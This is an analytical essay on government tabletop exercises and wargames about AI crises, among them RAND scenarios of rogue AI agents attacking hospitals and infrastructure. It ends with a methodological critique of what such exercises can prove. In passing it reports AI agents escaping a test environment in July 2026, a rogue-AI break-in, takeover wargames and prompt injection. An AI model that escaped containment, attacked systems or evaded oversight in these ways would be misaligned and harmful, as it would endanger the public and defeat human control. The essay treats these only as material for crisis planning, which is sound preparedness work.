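Every group wanted to strike back. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Such a weapon might also disable the backup systems that the same players wanted for banks, food supplies and hospitals. Every group also wanted a back channel to China to be already in place, and some players asked for research into the motives of rogue AI. METR established a likely motive after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, but did not publish its findings until the following month.

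In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks, so officials would need another way to talk to companies and allies. Groups that missed this faced no consequences, because nobody was playing the agents. A red cell in that role could have listened in and exploited the mistake.

Two groups agreed that the government needed a message for the public but argued about what it should say. Some players wanted civilians to help, even by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others thought people would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

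### Three scenarios about China and biology

RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior security officials took part in six sessions of another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes the scenario, in which American intelligence learns that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that finds and repairs software flaws. The United States starts losing its secret access to Chinese networks as the flaws disappear. Within about a week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and Taiwan's networks fail as a typhoon approaches.

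Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access before it was lost. Some suggested stealing the model. They favored these actions without knowing whether China had ordered the attacks, had lost control of its own system, or was not involved.

In Robot Insurgency, players learned in the second turn that the attacker was an uncontrolled AI and that they needed China's help. If the same was true in Cyber Surprise, sabotage would have alienated China, the government best placed to stop the AI. Players who feared losing their access permanently had reason to hurry, but if they were wrong about the attacker, the damage would have been very hard to undo.

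*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise in which China begins a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year. A leading American company then says that it has reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players had to judge whether to believe the company. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted fast, aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal procedures. Those more worried about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players' responses depended heavily on what they meant by "AGI", a term that the company had defined, or at least could have defined, in its own favour.

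Viral Uplift, the scenario in which an AI-generated virus is accidentally released, was run ten times with senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons while the pandemic spreads. Shenk and colleagues found that players disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be just as useful against a natural outbreak. A health ministry could therefore justify paying for it before knowing how much AI adds to the danger.

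In *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, RAND also draws together 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026 to study loss of control. The games included Cyber Surprise and two energy scenarios, one in Europe and one on the Korean peninsula.

### Societal Warfare

In Societal Warfare, China exploits public anger about AI. It runs an influence campaign aimed at Americans who fear for their jobs or think AI is unsafe, and then physically attacks AI infrastructure. RAND ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, but RAND does not mention any serving officials.

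According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players struggled to separate genuine protest from foreign influence, hacking and sabotage in time to respond. They thought ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be too weak. They also noted that state and local officials would probably face the problem first, without a clear line of communication to federal agencies or much understanding of the systems involved.

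These problems are believable, and the confusion between levels of government resembles what happened after Hurricane Katrina. RAND also reports that players concluded the campaign worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because its messages were convincing. This result needs more caution, because all the players were on the president's committee and nobody was there to believe or reject the messages. It is the players' opinion of a story in which the campaign succeeds. Organisers could have tested it a little by showing the campaign's posts to a second group and asking for their reactions.

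The recommendations also go well beyond crisis response to measures a cabinet cannot arrange during a riot, including retraining workers and getting AI companies to make credible safety commitments.

### A European cabinet and its own AI model

The FlowGPT sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France had the strongest participants, because senior officials filled every cabinet seat. RAND Europe organised the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and based them on the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

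In the first turn, criminals are already misusing FlowGPT, and the cabinet has to decide how to treat the model's developer. The government has funded the company, so acting against it would mean admitting that official oversight failed and damaging a business that ministers hoped would become a national success. The cabinet also cannot reliably measure how dangerous the model is. Shamir and colleagues report that the players had to rely on the developer's assessment, which might be biased.

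Still, the cabinet has someone to call. In the second turn, the open-weight rival appears. Most of what a government could do about FlowGPT depends on the developer controlling access to the model. Once anyone can download a model, that control is gone:

| Action | FlowGPT | Open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|
| Close criminals' accounts | The developer can do it. | Criminals run their own copy and need no account. |
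| Add safeguards | The developer can change the model for all users. | Criminals can keep the old version or remove the safeguards. |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can switch it off. | Downloaded copies keep working. |
| Find out who uses it | The developer has records. | Nobody has a full record. |
| Threaten to end public funding | The developer has money to lose. | The government may not fund the rival, and its developer can't recall the copies anyway. |

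The second turn also changes how the first turn's decision looks. Suppose the cabinet spends the first turn persuading itself to restrict FlowGPT, despite the great political damage. The criminals then switch to the rival, and the country has hurt its own company for a few days' relief. The restriction might still be worthwhile if the cabinet used those days to repair the most exposed systems.

The government still has some options. Criminals who run the rival model on rented computers depend on a cloud provider, and a government with jurisdiction over that provider can order it to cut them off. Hospitals and power companies can also strengthen their defences against any model. Players suggested simulating attacks on critical systems to find weak points. This is sensible, but such tests take months, so the government would need to have run them before the crisis. The players found that their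 national agencies had no baseline assessment of which systems were exposed, so they couldn't decide which to protect first.

Players also found specific instructions for the most exposed organisations more useful than a general warning or silence. For example, a message telling hospitals which program to update would help more than one telling the whole country to be careful. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries. Wider sharing would help more victims, but it might show the criminals what the government knew.

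One of the main recommendations is for governments to have their own technical staff who can evaluate AI risks. The UK AI Security Institute does this work, and the scenario left the players with no source of information except the developer. The recommendation is still reasonable, because a cabinet that has to decide within hours can't build a testing team first.

### CISA, the Army and Congress

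The first exercise on AI incidents that the US government held with private companies, run by CISA in Virginia in June 2024, was much narrower. Experts from agencies and companies practised responding to a cyber incident involving an AI system. CISA planned to use the results in a playbook by the end of the year. CISA tested a draft of the playbook in a second exercise with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were starting to use AI, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

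CISA published the playbook in January 2025. Holding one exercise to find out what the plan should contain, and another to see whether people could use it, is a good model for other governments. The main limitation is that both exercises concentrated on sharing information about incidents that involve an AI system, such as hackers breaking into one. In a different emergency, such as AI agents attacking hospitals by themselves, a government would also need powers to make companies act, which a voluntary playbook cannot give it.

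The US Army held its AI exercises to get help from technology companies. In September 2025 it gathered about 15 chief executives, and the session led to Project ARIA, a set of projects on AI tools, budgeting and supplies (unrelated to NIST's programme of the same name). On 27 April 2026 it held a half-day follow-up at the Pentagon with 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike.

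The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a scenario in which an adversary in a future Indo-Pacific crisis uses AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders can respond. The organisers asked the executives which existing AI tools could help. The head of Army Cyber Command came away with 19 points to consider, none of them a specific product, despite the risk that companies would recommend what they sell. The obstacles included old equipment, incompatible networks and the Army's own policies. The Army hopes to start trials of promising tools within 30 to 90 days, which is soon enough to be useful against a threat that changes every few months.

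In July 2026, members and staff of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China took part in a simulation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* summarises the scenario. China holds a military exercise around Taiwan in 2027, and suspected Chinese cyberattacks then hit American ports, freight railways and airports, slowing the movement of troops and supplies. The attackers use AI to steal passwords and spread false information. They also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads so that it obeys the attacker.

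The players had to decide which networks to defend first, how to work with the private companies that run them, and how far to risk escalation. Members of Congress would not make most of these decisions in a real crisis, but they decide beforehand what powers and money the agencies have. The most useful result would therefore be a list of the points where the players wanted a power that the law does not give.

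In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). Officials, academics and business people held discussions in mixed breakout groups. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on the event.

### Wargames about the race to advanced AI

The game Intelligence Rising covers the years before a crisis. Teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and AI companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each team decides what to build and whether to cooperate, and the others have to respond. Organisers have run it for years with many different groups.

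Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a game of Intelligence Rising normally takes four to five hours. There is a version of about three hours, but Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told the outlet that shortening it "just doesn't work". The organisers also built an online version but find in-person games more instructive. RAND's two-hour format is much easier to fit into a minister's schedule, but players of Intelligence Rising have to deal with the consequences of decisions they made two hours earlier.

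The facilitators reviewed 43 games played over four years. They report that races between teams make the simulated world less stable, and that players often reach international agreements, though these are often fragile. Theft of AI technology through hacking is a recurring problem in the games. These are the impressions of facilitators who know the rules well, some of whom helped write the game. If the rules reward a team for getting ahead, for example, races will be common even among cautious players.

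The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, runs a wargame based on a similar idea. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI systems that speed up AI research until they far exceed human abilities. On its *About Us* page, the group offers to run the exercise for others or let them run it themselves. It has run the exercise for more than 200 people, including policymakers, according to a listing by SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff.

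Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI system in the AI Futures wargame and wrote about the experience in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and Adler's character became more capable with every round, including at training its own successors. The first task was to roll dice, so chance decided part of what followed.

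Adler saw at once that a person cannot think of plans as good as those of a system that is supposed to be far cleverer than people, so the other players may face an opponent who is too weak. Having a person play the AI is still an improvement on Robot Insurgency, where the agents could do only what the organisers had written. A person can react to the other players, for example by trying another data centre if the government team cuts the AI off from one.

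Both wargames probably suit strategic questions better than emergency planning. An official might learn from them why a rival government would break an agreement, but would not find out which ministry has the power to disconnect a cloud customer, because a single team makes all of a government's decisions.

### Comparing the findings

Four problems keep coming up in RAND's sessions, but they take different forms:

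| Problem | European sessions | Robot Insurgency | Cyber Surprise | Societal Warfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding when it is a crisis | Players debated this instead of responding | Not a main issue | Not a main issue | Players needed a clear strategy for escalating |
| Depending on developers | Only the developer could assess its model | The government lacked AI specialists and data | Players didn't know how far American models had progressed | The government needed a better view of AI development |
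| Identifying the attacker | The scenario named criminals | Uncertain until the second turn | Never settled | Too slow to be useful |
| Working with other countries | Negotiations were too slow | No quick way to cooperate, even with China | No ready plan for working with allies | No good way to identify attackers jointly |

An escalation threshold is a condition agreed in advance that moves an incident to a higher level of government response. The European participants felt the lack of one because their crisis had no obvious beginning. Criminals already attack companies every day, and FlowGPT let them do it faster and more often. Robot Insurgency began with 26 people already dead, so the seriousness of the incident was clear. Thresholds therefore matter most for attacks that build up gradually. A government could decide, for example, that its crisis centre takes over when AI agents have disrupted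 three hospitals within an hour.

Players in Viral Uplift also discussed thresholds, but these were for deterrence, such as what a hostile state would have to do before the United States retaliated. A national plan needs both kinds of threshold, and agreeing on one may not settle the other.

Developers can mislead a government by understating a model's dangers or by exaggerating its power. FlowGPT's developer would benefit if the cabinet thought its model was safe, while the company in Two Moonshots would benefit if the president thought its model was extraordinarily powerful. No single correction, such as assuming that every model is more dangerous than its developer says, would work in both cases. A government needs people who can test the model, but the players in Robot Insurgency noted that most of these people work for AI companies. Officials could borrow them quickly in a crisis, but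 would want specialists from a company other than the one under suspicion.

Slow attribution was a problem only in exercises where the organisers hid the attacker's identity. Its recurrence is therefore partly a result of how the exercises were designed, and is weaker evidence about a real crisis than it seems. The American scenarios still show why a delay would matter, because officials may lose their chance to act if they wait, or attack a government whose help they need if they guess. The better forensic tools that players asked for would help, as would deciding in advance which steps the government would take before it knows who is responsible.

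The weaknesses of international channels also differ by country. European players worried about how widely to share information and how to negotiate in time. American players wanted to identify attackers jointly with their allies, but in Robot Insurgency the essential partner was China. A hotline to a rival is hard to set up during a crisis, particularly while some advisers are recommending an attack on that rival. Governments would have to create one while relations are calm enough, and rehearse using it.

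Players in several exercises also complained that there was no plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in Washington in April 2025, in which conference participants played agencies such as the CIA and foreign governments such as China. They had uncertain intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company and signs of foreign interference. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual". Conference participants may not know what plans agencies have, so the remark is better evidence of what the players knew than of what the government has prepared. The complaint is stronger evidence when it comes from officials who would have to use such a plan, as some of the players in Robot Insurgency might.

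### Whether any government has gone further

No government appears to have held a full-scale exercise with AI as the main cause of the emergency, at least in public. In early December 2026, Nato ran Cyber Coalition, its largest cyber defence exercise. About 1,800 people from 29 member states and five partners spent a week defending digital versions of their countries against a red team. Ireland's players included staff from its health service and electricity company. But Alan Sewell, one of the lead planners, told The Irish Times that the exercise did not currently use AI (*'There is real pressure'*, 2026).

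A Nato official said in the same week that AI could cut the time between an attacker finding a flaw and exploiting it to hours or even minutes. Teams that defend against human attackers learn a lot that would help against AI, but they don't practise at that speed.

The UK plans to hold its largest home defence exercise in decades in 2027, involving ministers and hundreds of officials. The Straits Times' *Britain to test readiness for hybrid attack* (2026) reports that the exercise will last several days and cover threats such as cyberattacks, disinformation and sabotage. The government is keeping the scenario secret, so it is unclear how large a part AI will play, if any.

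In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relayed an Axios report that AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were also working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, telecommunications, power or water. They are reportedly discussing how to explain such an event to Congress. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, and said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Joint exercises would help both companies and the government. A company rehearsing alone can practise stopping its own model, but it has to guess what the government would order it to do, and the government has to guess in its own exercises how companies would respond.

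Nato's planners cite security and ethical concerns about using AI in Cyber Coalition. Their caution is understandable after the July 2026 tests, in which AI agents reached systems outside the test environment. Most of Cyber Coalition's players connect from their home countries, which gives an autonomous agent many possible ways out. Planners could start by having the human red team prepare several intrusions in advance and release one every few minutes. The defenders would then face something close to the pace of AI agents without any agents on the network.

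## What an exercise can prove

In the fictional hospital exercise, the government took 110 minutes to get the attackers' cloud accounts suspended, against a target of 75. Suppose the interior minister then asks parliament for a new emergency power, which would let a duty official order any cloud provider to cut off a customer immediately. A sceptical member of parliament wants to know why one morning of role-play justifies a law. The minister's argument needs five premises:

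1. The scenario resembles crises that could happen.
2. The players acted as they would in office.
3. The result came from the situation and not from the organisers' choices.
4. The gap is real, so the government does lack a power it would need.
5. Closing the gap would help in other crises too.

If all five premises are true, and the power would not do more harm than good, parliament has a good reason to grant it. But the premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. A sceptic who is 80 per cent sure of each, and thinks they are independent, should be only about 33 per cent sure of all five. The law may still be a good idea, because lawyers might support it for reasons unrelated to the exercise, but the minister should look for the weakest premise before drafting anything.

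### The scenario and the players

Many people would find Robot Insurgency, in which AI agents seize factories around the world, far-fetched. Smith and colleagues write that they chose to "lean into" loss of control because the danger could be very large, though its form is unclear. A critic might say that findings from an impossible crisis are worthless.

However, few findings depend on the whole story. Players in all four runs wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but doubted that the government could. That doubt would matter just as much if a hostile state had launched the attack. Organisers can check a finding by removing one detail of the scenario at a time and asking whether the finding still follows. The players' request for research into the motives of rogue AI fails this check because it depends on the most disputed part of the story.

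An extreme scenario is more informative when the players succeed than when they fail. A plan that copes with agents that reach a new hospital every minute would probably cope with slower ones, but a plan that fails at that speed might still work at a realistic one.

Players in a wargame know that nobody will die. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) defends wargames on this point by citing their "ecological validity", the extent to which people behave in a test as they would in real life. It argues that games absorb players more than surveys do, that organisers can recruit experienced officials, and that players have to argue with each other as real advisers would and face the consequences of their decisions. *Article Review 157* (Tecott, 2022) accepts that this may make wargames better than surveys but doubts that it makes them good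 enough. It is a leap to assume that players in a seminar room would think as policymakers would if the real decision could destroy cities.

How much the players' stress level matters depends on the finding. In the hospital exercise, three laws might have applied and nobody had compared them, which is true however calm the players were. But in Robot Insurgency, every group wanted to strike back at the AI agents, and that finding concerns how people behave under stress. It is weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do, because RAND asked for only light role-play and did not require players to represent the interests of the posts they held.

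At least one exercise did show in advance how the officer in charge would cope with a real attack. In May 2016, Greater Manchester Police took part in Winchester Accord, a mock terrorist attack on a shopping centre. The force duty officer, who runs the initial police response, was soon overwhelmed. In July, according to The Independent, another exercise simulated an attack in the City Room, a foyer of the Manchester Arena. Ten months later, a suicide bomber killed 22 people there.

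Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'* reports that by 26 minutes after the explosion, the duty officer was struggling to fill several roles and callers found it hard to get through. The officer denied being overwhelmed, but Sir John Saunders, who chaired the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), concluded that one person had too much to do. Greater Manchester Police admitted that it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the burden. Players in the 2016 exercise knew that the attack was fake, but the number of calls and tasks was realistic enough to expose the problem.

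### The organisers' influence

In the 1950s, two groups at RAND designed games about the Cold War. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their game, while the social scientists held back in theirs. The article attributes the difference to realism, because the social scientists' game engaged the players' emotions. But the groups differed in their training as well as their rules, so either could explain the result. Asking the mathematicians to play the social scientists' game would have helped separate the two explanations.

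Organisers can also steer a game while it is running, as the controllers of Millennium Challenge did. Tecott warns that adjudicators, the people who decide what each move achieves, often work quickly, in private and with their own aims. Some steer the game where they want without admitting to a "thumb on the scale". Even researchers with no stake in the answer may do something similar. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game with AI players, were surprised that it did not escalate to war, and then raised the stakes.

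Defenders of exercises can reply, correctly, that every test involves somebody's choices. Organisers can find out how much a choice matters by changing it and rerunning the exercise. Until they do, they should not claim that the result came from the situation alone.

### The gap and the remedy

When players say there is no plan, one may exist that they haven't read. RAND's notetakers were also looking for missing capabilities and plans, so they were almost certain to list some, however well prepared the government was.

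This premise is the easiest to check, and checking it doesn't take another exercise. A lawyer can read the statutes, and an official can ask each agency what plans it has. If no plan exists, somebody has to write one. If a plan exists but the players didn't know about it, they need training. If they followed the plan and it failed, the planners have to revise it. An after-action report that records only "no plan" could lead a government to write a second plan when it should have taught people to use the first.

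The last premise, that closing the gap would help in other crises, needs evidence from outside the exercise. The minister's new power would do nothing against attackers who use their own computers or a provider abroad. It would also exist between crises, when an official might misuse it or cut off an innocent customer. Officials could use Mengesha and colleagues' rating method to count the scenarios in which the power would help and those in which it would do harm.

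### What one run can show

An exercise might support three claims of very different strength: "this can go wrong", "this usually goes wrong" and "this fix works".

A single run of an exercise can prove that something can go wrong. For example, if a competent lawyer with the right papers took 40 minutes to choose between three laws, the run has shown that the choice can take that long. Many useful findings are like this, and a government can often act on them without knowing how common the problem is, especially if the repair is cheap.

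To show that it usually goes wrong, organisers need many runs with different people, since another lawyer might have known the answer. A few runs say surprisingly little about frequency. The table gives the standard 95 per cent range for how often a problem would occur if the organisers could repeat the exercise indefinitely:

| Runs in which the problem occurred | Range for the true frequency |
|---|---|
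| 2 of 4 | 7 to 93 per cent |
| 4 of 4 | 40 to 100 per cent |
| 7 of 7 | 59 to 100 per cent |
| 30 of 30 | 88 to 100 per cent |

If a problem affects half of all groups, it will appear in every group in a set of four about once in every 16 sets (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). So even if all four Robot Insurgency groups had trouble with something, the true share of groups affected might be below half. Seven runs, the number RAND held of Societal Warfare, would narrow the range of plausible values but still leave it wide.

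These ranges also understate the uncertainty, because they assume that the scenario stays the same and that each group is a random sample of the people who would be in charge. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario between runs, and most of their players were analysts. The researchers are waiting until they have enough runs before making any claims about trends.

Analysts who look for common themes afterwards can also mistake coincidence for a pattern. If players in four groups could raise 50 different complaints, and each complaint had an even chance of coming up in any one group, about three on average would come up in all four by luck. A report that leads with what "every group" said may be presenting those coincidences as its main findings.

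To show that a fix works, organisers have to compare groups that have it with groups that don't. Suppose three of four groups given a draft order to the cloud provider meet the 75-minute target, while only one of four groups without the draft does. If the draft made no difference and four of the eight groups were going to succeed anyway, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the draft's favour about 24 per cent of the time. If 15 of 20 groups with the draft met the target and 5 of 20 without it did, that probability would fall to about 1 in 500.

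### Wargames as experiments

Political scientists have started to run wargames on this larger scale, mainly to study crises that are too rare or too secret to observe directly. *Evidence of the unthinkable*, a study of nuclear decisions, opens with Sir Michael Quinlan's remark that no data exist from after 1945 on what happens once somebody uses a nuclear weapon. AI planners similarly have little or no data on the crises they are planning for.

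Lin-Greenberg and colleagues think wargames are better at explaining why something happens than at predicting what will happen. Tecott finds this too modest, because anyone who learns what causes a decision can also predict it a little better. Someone could hold either view and still distrust a single game. Tecott's case for prediction depends on well-designed games that organisers repeat many times.

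*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the largest example, in which 580 players in 115 teams played the same game about cyberattacks on nuclear weapons. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", whose nuclear-armed neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

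The researchers randomly gave each team one of four sets of facts. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Some were given both facts, and some neither. Everything else was identical, so a large difference between the groups would probably be due to the cyber weapons.

Many experts had expected fear to be the danger. A state that might lose control of its nuclear weapons would be tempted to use them first. The results pointed the other way:

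| What the team had | Teams that used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|
| A cyber weapon and no weakness | 21 per cent |
| A cyber weapon and a weakness | 11 per cent |
| A weakness only | none |
| Neither | none |

If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the cyber weapon. Chance alone would produce that pattern less than once in 500 times. The difference between 21 and 11 per cent is much less certain, because it represents about six teams against three. Players who had only the weakness often said that it made them more careful, although some teams responded by handing launch decisions to junior commanders or to a machine.

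The experiment is better evidence about what causes nuclear use than about how often it would happen. The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be, and only 16 per cent of the players had nuclear expertise. The teams also had no live opponent, and nothing they did in the first scenario affected the second. This made their decisions easy to compare, but it removed one of the features Lin-Greenberg and colleagues use to define a wargame, which is that players face the consequences of their decisions.

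The same method works for questions about AI. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran a randomised set of crisis games for players with at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that varying what players knew about a rival's use of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. This is a useful warning to scenario writers who assume that mentioning AI will greatly change players' decisions. It doesn't prove there is no effect, because a modest one is easy to miss without a great many games, and the result may not hold now that AI is far more capable than it was in 2023.

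### Whether exercises improve performance

An exercise can be useful training even if it proves nothing about policy. Most of the evidence for this comes from public health, and it is thin given how many exercises have been held.

Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed 86 studies of health emergency exercises. Participants commonly felt better prepared and understood their roles better, and organisations found gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at later work or at a real emergency, and the evidence of long-term effects was "very limited". Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 studies with lessons on how to design exercises. Ten described a single exercise, and most relied on participants' questionnaires and the designers' reflections. They mention observations by independent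 evaluators for only one. They call the effect on real emergencies an underdeveloped area of research. Ghanawi's *Simulation exercises for disaster preparedness* summarises a review of 29 articles that is favourable to exercises but still recommends more rigorous evaluation.

Researchers often measure participants' confidence, probably because it is easy to measure. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared after a tabletop exercise on a new respiratory disease. They may have been right, but people might give the same answer after an exercise that they enjoyed but that did not prepare them.

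Asking participants again later doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluation of a cross-border field simulation exercise* followed up a full-scale exercise on the Kenya-Tanzania border in 2019. The exercise involved about 300 people, of whom 121 answered the first survey and 57 answered another in 2022. The share who said the exercise had improved their understanding of emergency roles rose from 61 to 94 per cent. Living through Covid-19 may have taught respondents the value of what they had practised, or those who replied three years later may have been the ones who liked the exercise most.

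The best evidence from a real event comes from Manchester's hospitals. In March 2017, two months before the Arena bombing, 108 health staff discussed a mass-casualty attack in a tabletop exercise called Elsa. A week later, an operations-based exercise called Socrates sent 187 simulated casualties through the city's hospitals in real time. Both exercises used a new plan for dividing patients among hospitals, and the ambulance service followed that plan on the night of the bombing.

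For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed 86 people who had responded to attacks in 2017, nearly all in Manchester. Staff who had taken part in an exercise rated their own training higher, at 3.61 on average against 3.06 for those who had not. But they did not rate their own performance, or their organisation's command and communications, significantly higher. Training was the only one of 18 comparisons that showed a clear difference.

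The exercises might have helped without showing up in that comparison, because staff who had missed them worked beside colleagues who had attended and followed the same tested plan. In interviews, one responder described leaving operating theatres free for head injuries because of something learned in Socrates, and believed this saved lives. Others described fixing problems with blood supplies between the exercise and the attack. Twenty-four of the 28 people who had attended Socrates said it made a difference, compared with 5 of the 13 who had attended Elsa, which suggests that people learned more from practising the work than from discussing it.

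Skryabina and colleagues call this strong objective evidence. It is unusual evidence, but every measure was self-reported, and staff were not randomly assigned to the exercises. Patient records, such as the time from arrival to surgery, would have been a better test. Participants also thought it helped that the exercise was so recent, and one wondered whether the training would have worked as well after six months.

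### Plans that reassure without working

Some critics think the whole activity can do harm. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that many disaster plans are "fantasy documents" that have no chance of working and serve mainly as symbols of control.

The idea came from the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that ran aground off Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. The pipeline company, Alyeska, had a plan for a spill of 200,000 barrels. Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* lists the plan's assumptions: waves under two feet, light winds, flawless communications and perfect coordination between agencies. Under those conditions, the company expected to recover half the oil at sea.

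In reality, the company's emergency barge was out of use, with its floating barriers unloaded, and reloading them delayed it by ten hours. The responders had 4,000 gallons of chemicals for breaking up oil but needed nearly 500,000. By the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour had stopped the work. State regulators had insisted that the company include a large spill in its plan, and had approved the plan.

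Planners can produce such a document without lying. Clarke, in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, explains that the oil industry applied assumptions that were reasonable for small spills in sheltered water to a huge one. Guillén (2001), reviewing Clarke's book, similarly describes electricity companies basing plans for nuclear accidents on their experience of storms. Borrowing from a familiar disaster makes an unknown danger look like a manageable risk. Clarke and Perrow write of the Shoreham nuclear power station that organisations also use such plans to justify risky systems, both to themselves and to the public.

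An AI plan could easily repeat this mistake by following the familiar model of a cyberattack plan. Planners might assume that the developer will answer the telephone, that the company's logs will be accurate and that the agents will stay where they are. An exercise with the same assumptions would make matters worse, because officials would believe they had tested the plan. Even the hospital exercise has some of this weakness, since all the attackers' accounts are with one cooperative provider.

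But exercises can also show that a plan is a fantasy. An unannounced call-out of Alyeska's barge would have revealed the problem in a day. Clarke complains, among other things, that the companies involved in BP's 2010 oil spill had probably never tested their equipment at depth. According to Guillén, Clarke accepts that realistic planning has reduced the harm from several disasters. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to exercises that a plan cannot fail. Organisers can guard against this by writing down beforehand which result would lead them to conclude that the plan does not work.

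Critics also complain that whoever pays for an exercise chooses the threat. The donors behind Robot Insurgency include Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the dangers of AI. RAND began the research on its own initiative and says that donors have no influence over its findings. Critics can still object that money can affect which threats get an exercise at all. Government sponsors have the same power, as the American focus on terrorism after 2001 showed. A large number of exercises about one threat is therefore no evidence that the threat is large, though this does not make any particular finding false.

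Critics also worry that a vivid exercise will distort a minister's priorities. Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to happen as told but easier to imagine, and people tend to find such stories more believable. Schneider and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling's recollection that players came to see a crisis game as something real or possible. This absorption makes players' behaviour worth studying, so organisers cannot simply make their scenarios duller. But it can also outlast the game, as it did for the RAND analysts of the 1950s. A minister who has just spent three hours watching hospitals fail in an exercise is in a poor position to decide that afternoon whether hospitals or banks need the money more. Waiting a few weeks and looking at the wider risk assessment first would do little harm.

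### Questions nobody thought to ask

The best reply to these critics is that exercises turn up things analysts would not have looked for. Schelling defended crisis games at RAND in 1964, in an exchange of drafts with Robert Levine and William Jones. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine republished the arguments 27 years later because he thought they were still relevant. Schelling is also known for remarking that nobody, however clever, can list the things that would never occur to them. Other people can suggest some of those things.

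In the nuclear experiment, for example, about 30 per cent of the teams that had no cyber weapon in the second scenario wrote one into their plans anyway, and many made it central. The designers had set out to study what players would do with a weapon they had, but they also learned that some teams would assume they had one when they didn't. An analyst who only compared the four groups would have missed this.

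Some evidence counts against this defence. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers pandemic exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, reports that participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps. Countries that took part still said the exercises had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. Perhaps the main benefit was that officials got to know each other.

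Schelling's defence also justifies only treating a surprising idea from an exercise as a reason to investigate, which is less than enthusiasts sometimes claim. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the players were typical or the scenario likely. If a player points out that the attackers may be listening to the government's telephones, engineers can check. Policy should then be based on what the engineers find, because the exercise only raised the question.

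### Designs that prove more

Organisers who want stronger claims can start by repeating one scenario without changes. RAND's 52 runs averaged about six per scenario. If all 52 had used the same scenario and the same problem had come up every time, the lower end of the range would have been 93 per cent. But RAND would have learned much less about other crises, so the choice depends on whether the sponsor wants to find new problems or measure how often a problem occurs.

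Cabinet ministers will not play the same game 30 times. Organisers could run it with many small teams of deputies and duty officers, then once with ministers, and check whether the ministers' decisions fall within the range of the other teams' decisions. They would also need to work fast, because AI systems and players' beliefs about them would change greatly over the two years that Schneider and colleagues took to gather their teams. Language models could supply hundreds of runs overnight, but if they don't make decisions as real officials would, more runs would only give a more precise estimate of how the models behave.

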